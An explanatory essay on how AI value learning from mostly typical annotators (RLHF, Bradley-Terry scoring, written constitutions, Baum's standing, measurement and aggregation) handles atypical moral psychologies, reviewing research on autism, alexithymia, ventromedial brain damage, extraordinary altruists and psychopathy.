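# How value learning from typical populations handles atypical moral psychologies

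## How AI systems learn values from people, and whose values they learn

Value learning means getting an AI system's goals from evidence about what people want or approve of, instead of writing the goals by hand. The evidence usually comes from many people. Companies that build AI assistants train their systems on large amounts of human writing, study how users respond, and pay workers to compare answers.

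Most of the people behind this evidence think and feel about right and wrong in broadly similar ways, but some people do not. Psychopathy, a set of traits that includes shallow emotion and a lack of guilt, is the best-known case. Autism, alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions), certain brain injuries and unusually strong altruism can also change some part of moral thinking, feeling or conduct. A stable, uncommon pattern of this kind is called an atypical moral psychology, which does not imply that the person is worse. Learning values from a mostly typical population raises the questions of whether the resulting systems represent atypical people accurately and whether these people's values should help decide what the systems do.

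### Learning from choices

Developers use human judgments because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they cannot yet define a good one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the methods for learning from these judgments to economics, philosophy, and control engineering. The central idea, that people's choices reveal their preferences, came from economics.

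Inferring people's preferences from their choices requires a theory of how preferences produce choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the theory AI researchers use most, Boltzmann rationality. Under this theory, the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the value the person expects from c and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. When β is large, the person almost always takes the best option. The theory assumes that people have definite preferences and sometimes make mistakes when acting on them.

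Choices alone do not show whether a person wanted the outcome or made a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a rule favouring simpler explanations cannot exclude absurd ones, such as that a person is trying to get as little of what they want as possible. Designers therefore have to make an assumption about how people err. This assumption does little harm when someone chooses as most others do, but for someone who chooses differently, it can determine whether the system interprets the choice as an unusual value or a mistake.

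A user might well ask an assistant whether to break a promise. The user has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but on Friday a flood shelter asks for drivers, and a day of driving would help a dozen strangers. Answer A advises keeping the promise. Answer B advises apologising to the friend and driving for the shelter. There is no test for which answer is correct, so developers rely on people's preferences instead.

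### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) breaks into four steps. Annotators, the people whose comparisons or ratings serve as training data, first rank possible outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as helpfulness. If several annotators judged the same outputs, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority. They then use the results to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any output, including ones no annotator has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

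How developers collect the comparisons affects how much of an annotator's judgment they record. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the method, Lambert contrasts interfaces that allow a tie with an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, which had no neutral middle and so forced annotators to favor one answer. Annotators also work from detailed instructions that outsiders seldom see. Whatever the scale, almost every developer then reduces each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. An annotator who finds it shameful to abandon the friend therefore contributes the same data as one who leans slightly toward keeping the promise.

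To get from such pairs to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with β set to 1. Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.0. The gap is 1.4 and exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, so the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer the advice to keep the promise with probability 1/1.25, or 80%. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training works in reverse, searching for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

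The formula has no term for the person judging, so it gives each answer one score for everybody and treats all variation in people's choices as chance. Suppose a hundred annotators each compare A and B once, and eighty choose A. All hundred might be torn, each choosing A on four days out of five. Or eighty might always choose A, while the other twenty always choose B because they hold that a stranger's need counts for as much as a friend's. The data are the same in both cases, and so is the fitted gap of about 1.4 between the two scores. Fitting all annotators together, as if one person had made every comparison, gives a single score called the pooled reward. A system trained hard to maximize it can end up giving the majority's answer nearly every time in either case.

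Lambert lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the field's open questions. The classic justification for describing a person's preferences with one number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which holds only for preferences that meet certain consistency conditions. Lambert writes that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one. This is a problem even with typical annotators. The method still works well enough to be useful because many practical judgments, such as whether an explanation is clear, do not divide people very deeply, though moral judgments more often do.

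### Written principles and AI feedback

By 2026, human comparisons were one input among several. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists pairwise preferences and rubrics (written grading criteria) as two dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers nobody can simply check. Developers also publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents one such document as a target that the company trains toward and evaluates against. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training to produce synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and to rank responses.

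An AI model can now do the annotator's job by applying such a document. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, gives a model the complete text of Claude's constitution, a prompt and several candidate responses. It instructs the model to explain in two or three sentences which response is best by the constitution's principles, and then to give that response's number. If the flood-shelter question went through this procedure, no human would compare A with B.

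AI developers still use human annotators. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes post-training (the stage after a model has learned from raw text) aimed at the values in the constitution, and says that it still engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public and crawled web data, data from partners, user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, text generated by earlier OpenAI models, and material that experienced professionals wrote for training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, academic studies find that AI preference data perform comparably to human data, yet the leading laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know the exact balance of human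 and AI preference data in the latest models.

The Bradley-Terry model therefore no longer describes all of training, and what is true of a pooled reward may not be true of a finished assistant. But written principles do not remove the population's influence. A principle such as "be honest and considerate" does not settle whether the user should drive for the shelter. Coyne observes that when a language model applies the principle anyway, it draws on meanings and moral intuitions from the vast body of text it first learned from. Mostly typical people wrote that text, so their judgments still shape the assistant, but in a way that makes it harder to count who agreed with what.

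### Alignment targets and Baum's three decisions

All these techniques leave open what the system should be aligned with. Developers choose this alignment target, which could be one user's wishes, a written set of principles, or the combined values of humanity. The target can be narrower than the phrase "human values" suggests. When OpenAI researchers described InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, in 2022, they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning their own as researchers and, by proxy, their company's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a far broader target, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which consists of the wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target. They would align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and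 have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

Basing an AI system's values on those of a whole society requires deciding whose values count and how. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) divides this problem into three decisions, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

Standing concerns whose values are included in an AI system. In Baum's example, a self-driving car learns how to drive from its occupants. They like to arrive early, so the car drives fast, and everybody outside it breathes the extra pollution without having had a say. Baum also asks whether children, future generations, animals and, in passing, "antisocial psychopaths" should have standing. Those without standing can still be protected, since a car that isn't designed to follow children's opinions about speed can still brake for them.

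Measurement is the procedure for finding out what each included person values. Asking people, watching what they do, and estimating what they would think after long reflection can give widely different results. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount future gains and losses. The estimates range from −6% to infinity, and much of the spread seems to come from the method. In the flood-shelter case, a person may say that the dozen strangers matter more but spend Saturday carrying the friend's sofa. A system that learns from surveys would then record the opposite values from one that learns from conduct.

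Aggregation combines individual values into something the system can act on, which can be hard even with three people. In the example, a third answer, C, could advise the user to ask the friend for release from the promise and to go only if the friend agrees. One person ranks the answers A, C, B. Another ranks them C, B, A. The third, who thinks that asking just pressures the friend, ranks them B, A, C. The group then prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority preferences can form such a cycle. A Bradley-Terry model fit to these votes gives all three answers the same score, so the scores don't show the cycle. Weighing how strongly each person feels might break the deadlock, but some people hold values that they refuse to trade. If one person thinks that nobody may ever break a promise and another thinks that nobody may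 ever put a private promise before strangers in need, a designer who caps the strength of both views distorts them.

Baum's main claim is that designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI. A process for collecting society's views needs a starting electorate before it can collect any views, including views about who belongs in that electorate. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. In its essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI reaches a similar position from the practical side, writing that in ethics "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum (a different author) and Slavkovik (2025) extend the argument to models trained on human feedback. They argue that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a moral decision, and that a learned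 model can hide it.

Seth Baum argues that designers must decide whose values count and how to combine them, which severely limits two common reasons for using society's values. One is the hope that engineers can then avoid taking moral positions of their own. The other, which he calls procedural, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so that designers do not impose their own ethics on everyone else. Designers already impose some of their ethics, however, when they make those choices. The procedural reason would seem to give an unusual person the same claim to a say as anyone else, but whether that person gets one still depends on whose values the designers decide to count.

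### Accuracy and influence

One of the twenty annotators who always choose B is a woman who gives a stranger's need the same weight as a friend's. Whether a system represents her accurately is a question of fact. Researchers can ask her what the user should do and why, then compare her answers with the system's predictions. The system might wrongly predict that she would keep the promise, because most people would. It might also predict her choice correctly but wrongly attribute it to indifference toward the friend.

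Whether her judgment should affect the advice that other users receive is an ethical question, which accurate prediction cannot answer. A company could model her perfectly but use the model only when she is the one asking. It could also give her an equal vote on the assistant's general conduct but misread the vote, so that having it does her no good. A man might also choose B, but because he would enjoy the friend's distress. An accurate system would tell the two of them apart, which a tally of A's and B's cannot do. Someone would still have to decide whether his reason should count as much as hers, less, or not at all.

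## What makes a moral psychology atypical

The impartial woman and the spiteful man in the flood-shelter example make the same choice, but their moral psychologies differ. Separating moral judgment, moral emotion, moral motivation and conduct helps describe how each person differs from the majority. Someone can be unusual in any one of these and otherwise ordinary.

Moral judgment is what a person says is right, wrong or permissible. Moral emotion is what the person feels, such as guilt after breaking a promise or compassion for people whose houses have flooded. Moral motivation is what moves the person to act, which might be concern for a victim, respect for a rule or a wish to look good. Conduct is what the person does. Someone might judge that driving for the shelter is right, feel nothing for the strangers it helps, and drive anyway because the neighbours are watching. Another person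 might feel enough compassion to cry at the news but still not help.

Judgment is the easiest of the four to study, because researchers can ask people to rate stories. They measure emotion with questionnaires and bodily signs, such as how much a person sweats at a disturbing picture. They study conduct by putting real money at stake or by looking for people who have already done something unusual. They have to infer motivation from when and for whom a person acts. The comparisons used to train a reward model record little besides judgments.

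An atypical moral psychology is a stable, uncommon pattern in at least one of these four components. "Stable" means the pattern lasts and appears across situations, which excludes a bad week or a single odd answer. The pattern need not be inborn, since a brain injury can produce it in an adult. "Uncommon" has no natural cut-off and depends on the population used for comparison.

### Rarity, disorder and wrongness

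How rare a pattern is, whether it is a disorder, and whether it leads people to act wrongly are separate questions. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) reports that 473 people in the United States received a kidney from a living, anonymous stranger in 2021. That is fewer than two donors per million Americans, but donating a kidney to a stranger is not a symptom of a disorder. Alexithymia is far more common. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* (Patil, Melsbach and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 10% of the general population has it to a clinically significant degree, yet describes it as a subclinical condition. Autism is a formal diagnosis, but having it does not show that a person's moral judgments are mistaken.

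Cruel wishes can also be fairly common. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the causes of mass atrocities, describes a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. The national samples were small, but even the lowest rates are similar to that of alexithymia. We therefore cannot tell whether a wish is good from how many people share it.

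### Why fanaticism is different

Someone who wants unbelievers to burn forever often has an extreme ideology rather than an atypical moral psychology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Followers of fanatical movements are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Some just conform to the group, some are opportunists, and many can eventually reform.

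Fanaticism differs from an atypical moral psychology in what explains the person's views. A fanatic has adopted a doctrine and a set of loyalties, and might have held quite different views in another movement or country. A patient who stopped feeling guilt after a brain injury did not learn this from anyone and would lack guilt in any movement. Stability alone does not distinguish the two, because the essay also describes the most committed fanatics as practically impossible to persuade. People can also hold strong convictions without being fanatics. The essay's example is Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence.

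An atypical psychology and an extreme doctrine can occur together. According to the essay, leaders of fanatical movements were often malignant narcissists, unlike most of their followers. Doctrine can also lead to admirable conduct. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, which reviews research on unusual altruism, notes that extreme altruists give reasons ranging from religious faith to an explicit theory about maximizing everyone's welfare. Classifying such altruists as psychologically atypical therefore requires evidence about their lasting traits as well as their beliefs.

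### Autism and accidental harm

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social interaction and communication and usually involves repetitive behaviour or narrow interests. Much of the research on autistic moral judgment concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. This ability matters most when an action's result differs from what the person intended, as when someone causes a death by an innocent mistake.

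Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, tested such cases with 13 autistic adults and 15 neurotypical (non-autistic) adults. Each participant read 24 short stories, six of each of four kinds: nobody intended or suffered harm, a character caused a death by accident, a character tried to cause a death and failed, or a character caused a death on purpose. Participants rated each action from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible).

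The autistic and neurotypical groups differed reliably only on accidents, which the autistic participants judged more harshly. Across all the stories with innocent intentions, including those where nothing went wrong, the autistic group's average rating was 4.59, against 5.54 for the neurotypical group. Neurotypical participants also rated failed attempts as clearly worse than accidents, while the autistic group did not reliably rate the two differently. Yet the same autistic adults did as well as a neurotypical group on a standard test of understanding false beliefs. They apparently knew what the character believed but gave it less weight when someone died.

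Moran and colleagues call this a deficit, although they also write that the task has no truly correct or incorrect answers and that neurotypical people differ in how much they blame accidents. Dempsey, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children*, object to treating small departures from the average as deficits. They designed their study with autistic community members and describe autistic moral thinking as different, while acknowledging that some differences may cause trouble between people. Their wording fits the evidence better, because a rating of 3 where most people give 5 shows a disagreement about how much outcomes matter but does not by itself show an error.

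The finding is based on 13 people with an average IQ of 120, whom the researchers recruited through an Asperger's association. Later work gives it moderate support. Patil and colleagues list several studies in which autistic people judged accidents more harshly, and one, by Baez and colleagues, that found the opposite. *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures* reports that vivid wording can raise the punishment that autistic participants assign for accidents. *Visual Encoding of Social Cues Contributes to Moral Reasoning* reviews the wider field and finds no consensus on a model of moral reasoning in autism. Some studies find moral reasoning intact, and others find small differences. Harshness about accidents is not unique to autism. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports it in young people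 who grew up in institutions.

### Refusing money from a bad cause

Ratings of stories do not show what people do when they can gain from doing wrong. Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, tested this in Brazil with 20 autistic participants and 28 controls, aged 14 to 25. In half the trials, participants could give up their own money so that a children's charity received a donation. In the other half, they could earn money by letting a donation go to "No Dogs and Cats", an organisation that aimed to clean the streets by exterminating stray animals. Participants could gain or lose between 1 and 8 Brazilian reais, and the donations ranged from 4 to 32. Each person made 256 decisions, half of them in front of a witness, and the researchers carried out one decision chosen at random.

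Both groups liked the charity and detested the other organisation, which they rated 0.0 and 0.3 out of 10 on average. But in private, the autistic participants refused its money far more often. Their odds of refusing were 64 times those of the controls. The direction of this difference is much more certain than its size, because the standard error that Hu and colleagues report implies a 95% interval from about 3 to nearly 1,300. The autistic group was not reliably more willing to pay for the charity, so the result does not show greater generosity in general.

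Controls chose the moral option slightly more often when someone was watching, while the autistic participants' choices did not change reliably. This fits the idea that reputation matters less to the autistic participants, but the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

Hu and colleagues describe the autistic participants as "more inflexible" in following a moral rule. The advocacy site NeuroClastic objects, in *Autistic people care too much research says*, that the researchers treat a refusal to support a bad cause as a symptom. The objection is fair, because researchers would probably also have called it a defect if the autistic participants had taken the money and the controls had refused it. Finding experimentally that two groups differ does not establish which group's conduct should be the standard.

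NeuroClastic also disputes that autistic people have a worse theory of mind, arguing that they interact differently from other people. *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, by contrast, treats difficulty understanding other people's mental states as a main influence on autistic people's social and moral abilities. Either view is compatible with autistic people caring about others. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay*, a review of research on moral cognition, reports that autistic people without intellectual disability show normal bodily responses to other people's suffering.

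### Alexithymia and what a dilemma measures

The stereotype of autistic people as cold may come partly from alexithymia. Patil and colleagues cite estimates that 40–65% of autistic people have it, compared with about 10% of the general population. Researchers who compare an autistic group with a neurotypical one can therefore easily mistake an effect of alexithymia for an effect of autism.

To separate the two, they used sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In an impersonal dilemma, the participant might divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In a personal dilemma, the participant might push someone to their death to save the others. Psychologists call choosing to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the moral theory that the best action is the one that does the most good overall, and call refusing "deontological", after theories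 based on duties and rights.

Patil and colleagues analysed the answers of 15 autistic adults and 16 controls. Seven of the autistic participants and none of the controls scored above the clinical cut-off for alexithymia. On personal dilemmas, the autistic group chose the sacrifice about 12 percentage points less often, but the 95% interval ran from 27 points less to 4 points more, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. Within the autistic group, stronger autistic traits were associated with refusing the sacrifice, and stronger alexithymic traits with accepting it. The researchers suggest that these opposite tendencies cancelled out. In their account, autistic traits bring more personal distress, which makes people averse to doing harm, and alexithymic traits bring less concern for the victim.

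This explanation would account for some conflicting results, but it depends on a statistical model with several variables fitted to 15 people, and the link between alexithymia and lower concern for the victim was only marginally significant. *Selective impairment of cognitive empathy for moral judgment* (2012) found autistic adults more willing to make the sacrifice in personal dilemmas, but it used only one dilemma of each kind, and Patil and colleagues did not reproduce the result. *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia* (2015), by Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, compared autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia. Alexithymia predicted moral judgments only in the non-autistic group, which gives limited support to the idea that it explains unusual autistic judgments.

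*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) describes a deeper problem with dilemmas of this kind. A person may choose to sacrifice one to save five out of greater concern for the five, less concern about killing, or a preference for acting over standing by, so the choice alone doesn't show the person's reason.

Researchers can separate concern for results from aversion to harm by adding dilemmas in which the harm does not pay. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies*, gave 1,170 people aged 17 to 24 six pairs of stories. In one story, smothering a crying baby saves a group of townspeople from soldiers who would kill them. In its partner, smothering the baby only saves them from forced labour in a quarry. If R₁ is the share of harmful actions a person rejects when harm brings the better result,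 and R₂ is the share rejected when it does not, then

U = R₂ − R₁

D = R₁ / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person's answers depend on the results, and D measures how consistently the person rejects harm when results do not decide the answer. On average, the participants rejected 54% of the harmful actions that brought better results and 68% of those that did not. These averages give U = 0.68 − 0.54 = 0.14 and D = 0.54/(1 − 0.14), or about 0.63.

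In this much larger sample, people with more alexithymia had lower D scores but no higher U scores, meaning that they rejected harm less strongly but were no more concerned with saving lives. The participants filled in questionnaires about themselves and judged imaginary cases, so the result is weak evidence about whether people with more alexithymia would treat anyone worse.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

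Brain injuries give clearer evidence that emotion can affect judgment, because the change in emotion has a known cause. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, helps to produce emotions, especially social ones such as guilt and compassion. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people who were injured there as adults, four by a burst aneurysm and two by tumour surgery. It compared them with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people.

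All six patients had abnormally weak bodily reactions to emotionally charged pictures. A clinician who did not know the study's hypotheses rated their loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt as severe in five and mild to moderate in the sixth. Their general intelligence was largely intact, and earlier research had found that people with such damage still know social and moral rules.

Each participant answered 50 questions about imaginary situations. The patients' answers were normal on non-moral problems and on impersonal dilemmas. On personal dilemmas, their odds of endorsing the harmful act were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other brain-damaged group. The whole difference came from 13 hard cases, such as smothering one's baby to save several people. In eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it, every patient rejected the act,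 as nearly everyone else did.

The patients therefore still had their sense of right and wrong. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they relied on explicit rules because they lacked the usual emotional reaction. Rules against harm are enough to decide the easy cases, but in the hard ones they conflict with a rule in favour of saving more people. Unlike the later study by Wu and colleagues, this one cannot separate concern for results from weaker aversion to harm, although the patients' loss of empathy makes weaker aversion the more likely explanation.

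Moran and colleagues describe a later study that gave patients with this damage the same stories about accidents and failed attempts that Moran's team gave to autistic adults. The patients were unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm, judging them permissible even though they seemed to understand that the character meant to kill someone. Autistic adults were instead unusually strict about accidents, and a general difficulty with moral stories would not produce such opposite results.

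Six patients are too few to show how much people with this injury vary. The damage also does not blunt all emotion. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects it, patients with this damage reject unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. According to an account of the 2007 study by the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, the researchers cautioned that answers about imaginary cases cannot predict what patients would do in real ones.

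### Extraordinary altruists

People who donate a kidney to a stranger behave unusually. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied them for more than a decade. In the study with Amormino and Ploe, her group preregistered its predictions and compared 61 donors with 58 controls of similar age, sex, race and education.

The donors' moral judgments differed from those of controls in only a few ways. Donors cared more about harm, but not about fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. Each additional point on the harm scale multiplied the odds that a participant was a donor by 2.17 (95% interval 1.08 to 4.34). Donors also agreed more strongly with impartial beneficence, the view that people should help others regardless of who they are, even when it requires personal sacrifice. They did not differ on instrumental harm, the view that harming some people to help more can be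 right. The prediction that donors would value benevolence and universal concern more highly in life also failed. Donors and ventromedial patients can both look "utilitarian", but for nearly opposite reasons, because donors are more willing to make sacrifices for a stranger and the patients are more willing to harm one.

To learn whether such people share lasting traits, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) compared 347 altruists with 207 controls in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*. Besides kidney donors, the altruists included heroic rescuers, liver and bone marrow donors, and humanitarian aid workers. Five of the six groups scored higher than controls on honesty-humility, a personality trait that involves not exploiting others for personal gain. The exception was the liver donors, a group of only 12. Honesty-humility also stood out when the researchers compared the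 altruists with samples from a separate pool of more than 300,000 people.

The study also measured how quickly people's generosity falls as the recipient becomes more distant. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and chose between keeping money and giving it to someone on the list. Their choices followed the formula

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

where N is the recipient's place on the list, v is how much the participant would give up for that person, V₀ is the undiscounted amount, and k measures how steeply generosity falls. If k is 0.05, the participant would give up a sixth of V₀, or 17%, for person number 100. The researchers' estimates put k for donors to strangers at about a quarter of its value for controls, which in this example would raise the share to about 43%. The estimate is rough, with an interval from about a tenth to two thirds of the controls' value. Liver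 donors, aid workers and people who gave a kidney to someone they had chosen also discounted less steeply than controls. Rescuers and marrow donors did not reliably do so.

These results support the idea that many altruists are moved by concern for distant people, not only by a doctrine or a wish for praise. But the altruists had already acted when the researchers tested them, so the study cannot show that the traits came first. Ordinary adults in two further samples failed to predict which traits would set altruists apart, so popular ideas about altruists are unreliable.

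There is less evidence about altruists' emotions. Four of the six groups reported less personal distress in emergencies than controls did, whereas Patil and colleagues' autistic participants reported more than their controls. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* describes a study in which the right amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded more strongly to fearful faces in 19 donors than in 20 controls. The British Psychological Society reports on another study, in which brain activity while feeling pain and while watching a stranger in pain overlapped more in 25 donors than in 27 controls.

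Marsh's "caring continuum", with altruists at one end and psychopathy at the other, is probably too simple even for altruists. The kidney donors did have lower psychopathy scores, but *Psychopathy and Pride* finds that heroic and antisocial behaviour tend to go together in the general population. Running into a burning building may take fearlessness, whereas kidney donors deliberate for weeks.

### Where the four cases differ

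People with atypical moral psychologies can be less scrupulous than the majority, but they can also be more scrupulous. Autistic participants turned down money that others accepted, and kidney donors underwent surgery for strangers. Greater strictness can also mean blaming someone for an innocent accident, so it is not always better.

| Case | Judgment | Emotion | Motivation | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
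| Autism | Often harsher on accidental harm; otherwise mostly typical | More personal distress; normal bodily response to others' suffering | Perhaps less concern for reputation | More refusals of money from a bad cause in one small experiment |
| Alexithymia | Weaker rejection of harm in dilemmas, without more concern for results | Difficulty identifying own feelings; perhaps less concern for victims | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence |
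| Ventromedial damage | More acceptance of personal harm that saves more people; more lenient on failed attempts | Much less guilt, empathy and embarrassment; sometimes more anger | Little direct evidence | More rejection of unfair offers in a bargaining game |
| Extraordinary altruism | More concern about harm and more support for impartial help | Less personal distress; stronger response to others' fear and pain in small studies | More concern for distant people | Costly or risky help, often to strangers |

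## What psychopathy changes in moral judgment, and what it leaves intact

People high in psychopathy feel and often behave differently from most people. Researchers have found it much harder to establish whether they also judge right and wrong differently. Early experiments suggested that psychopaths could not tell a moral wrong from a breach of etiquette. Later experiments found nearly normal judgments, and studies using newer methods have found a difference that the older methods could not isolate. This matters for value learning because annotators supply judgments. If someone who feels no guilt gives the same answers as everyone else, those answers are weak evidence of what that person cares about.

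### How researchers measure psychopathy

In the 1940s, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley defined psychopathy by personality rather than crime. He described people without remorse, shame or nervousness who seemed charming, intelligent and normal, and he thought some would never break the law. The standard instrument today, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), gives crime more weight. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, explain that the psychologist Robert Hare developed it with prisoners. Three of its 20 items concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of crimes committed.

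To use the checklist, a trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files and scores each item 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Researchers most often classify someone as a psychopath at a score of 30 or above, but some use a cut-off of 25 or 26. The same person can therefore count as a psychopath in one study and as a comparison subject in another.

*Rational, emotional, or both?* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes four groups, or facets, that include most of the items. The Interpersonal facet covers superficial charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation. The Affective facet covers lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. The Lifestyle facet covers impulsivity, irresponsibility and living off other people, and the Antisocial facet covers poor self-control and a record of trouble that often starts in childhood. People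 who score high on one facet tend to score high on the others, but someone can have a high total without scoring high on all four. The four Affective items contribute at most 8 points, so in principle a person could score 0 on all of them and still reach 32.

Outside prisons, researchers mostly measure psychopathy with questionnaires. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale asks people to rate 26 statements from 1 to 4. Sixteen measure primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative traits, with statements such as "I enjoy manipulating other people's feelings". The other ten measure secondary psychopathy, which is mostly impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Questionnaires can reach thousands of people cheaply, but they rely on honest answers, and psychopathic traits include dishonesty.

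Researchers increasingly treat psychopathy as a matter of degree, whichever instrument they use. Sanz-García and colleagues describe several lines of evidence that it is an extreme form of normal personality, with no sharp line between people who have it and people who do not.

### How common psychopathy is

Psychopathy has no natural boundary, so its prevalence depends on where researchers draw one. Sanz-García and colleagues combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%, and the combined estimates varied with the instrument and the people tested.

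| Group | Estimated prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Measured with the PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Measured with other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Employees of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

Other instruments give prevalence estimates more than four times the PCL-R's, partly because their criteria can be loose. Two of the student studies counted anyone as psychopathic who agreed with at least half of the 16 primary statements on the Levenson scale. But studies with different instruments also tested different kinds of people. When Sanz-García and colleagues accounted for sample type, the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. The high figure for employees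 comes from only three studies with 668 people, so it is poor evidence that psychopathy is common among employees.

The choice of definition matters less if every definition is strict. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to the personality scores of 682 people and found consistently low rates. Rates in prison are much higher. At the usual PCL-R cut-off of 30, about 16% of male and 10% of female prisoners in the North American reference samples count as psychopaths. If annotators resembled the general population, the PCL-R would classify about one in a hundred of them as a psychopath, and the other instruments about five.

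### Moral wrongs and breaches of convention

Most people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is wrong only by custom and would be fine if the restaurant allowed it, but hitting a waiter would be wrong even with the restaurant's permission. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that imprisoned psychopaths did not draw this distinction. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) illustrates the finding with these two acts, which adult psychopaths typically judge equally forbidden. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy. On his account, people learn that hitting is a special kind of wrong because the victim's distress upsets them, and someone who isn't upset by distress never learns it.

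Oddly, however, the adults erred by calling nearly everything forbidden, whereas young people with psychopathic traits called most things permissible. Cima and colleagues point out that a lack of emotion does not explain why the error should reverse with age, and that the test used scenarios written for children. Another possibility is that the adult prisoners wanted to look reformed.

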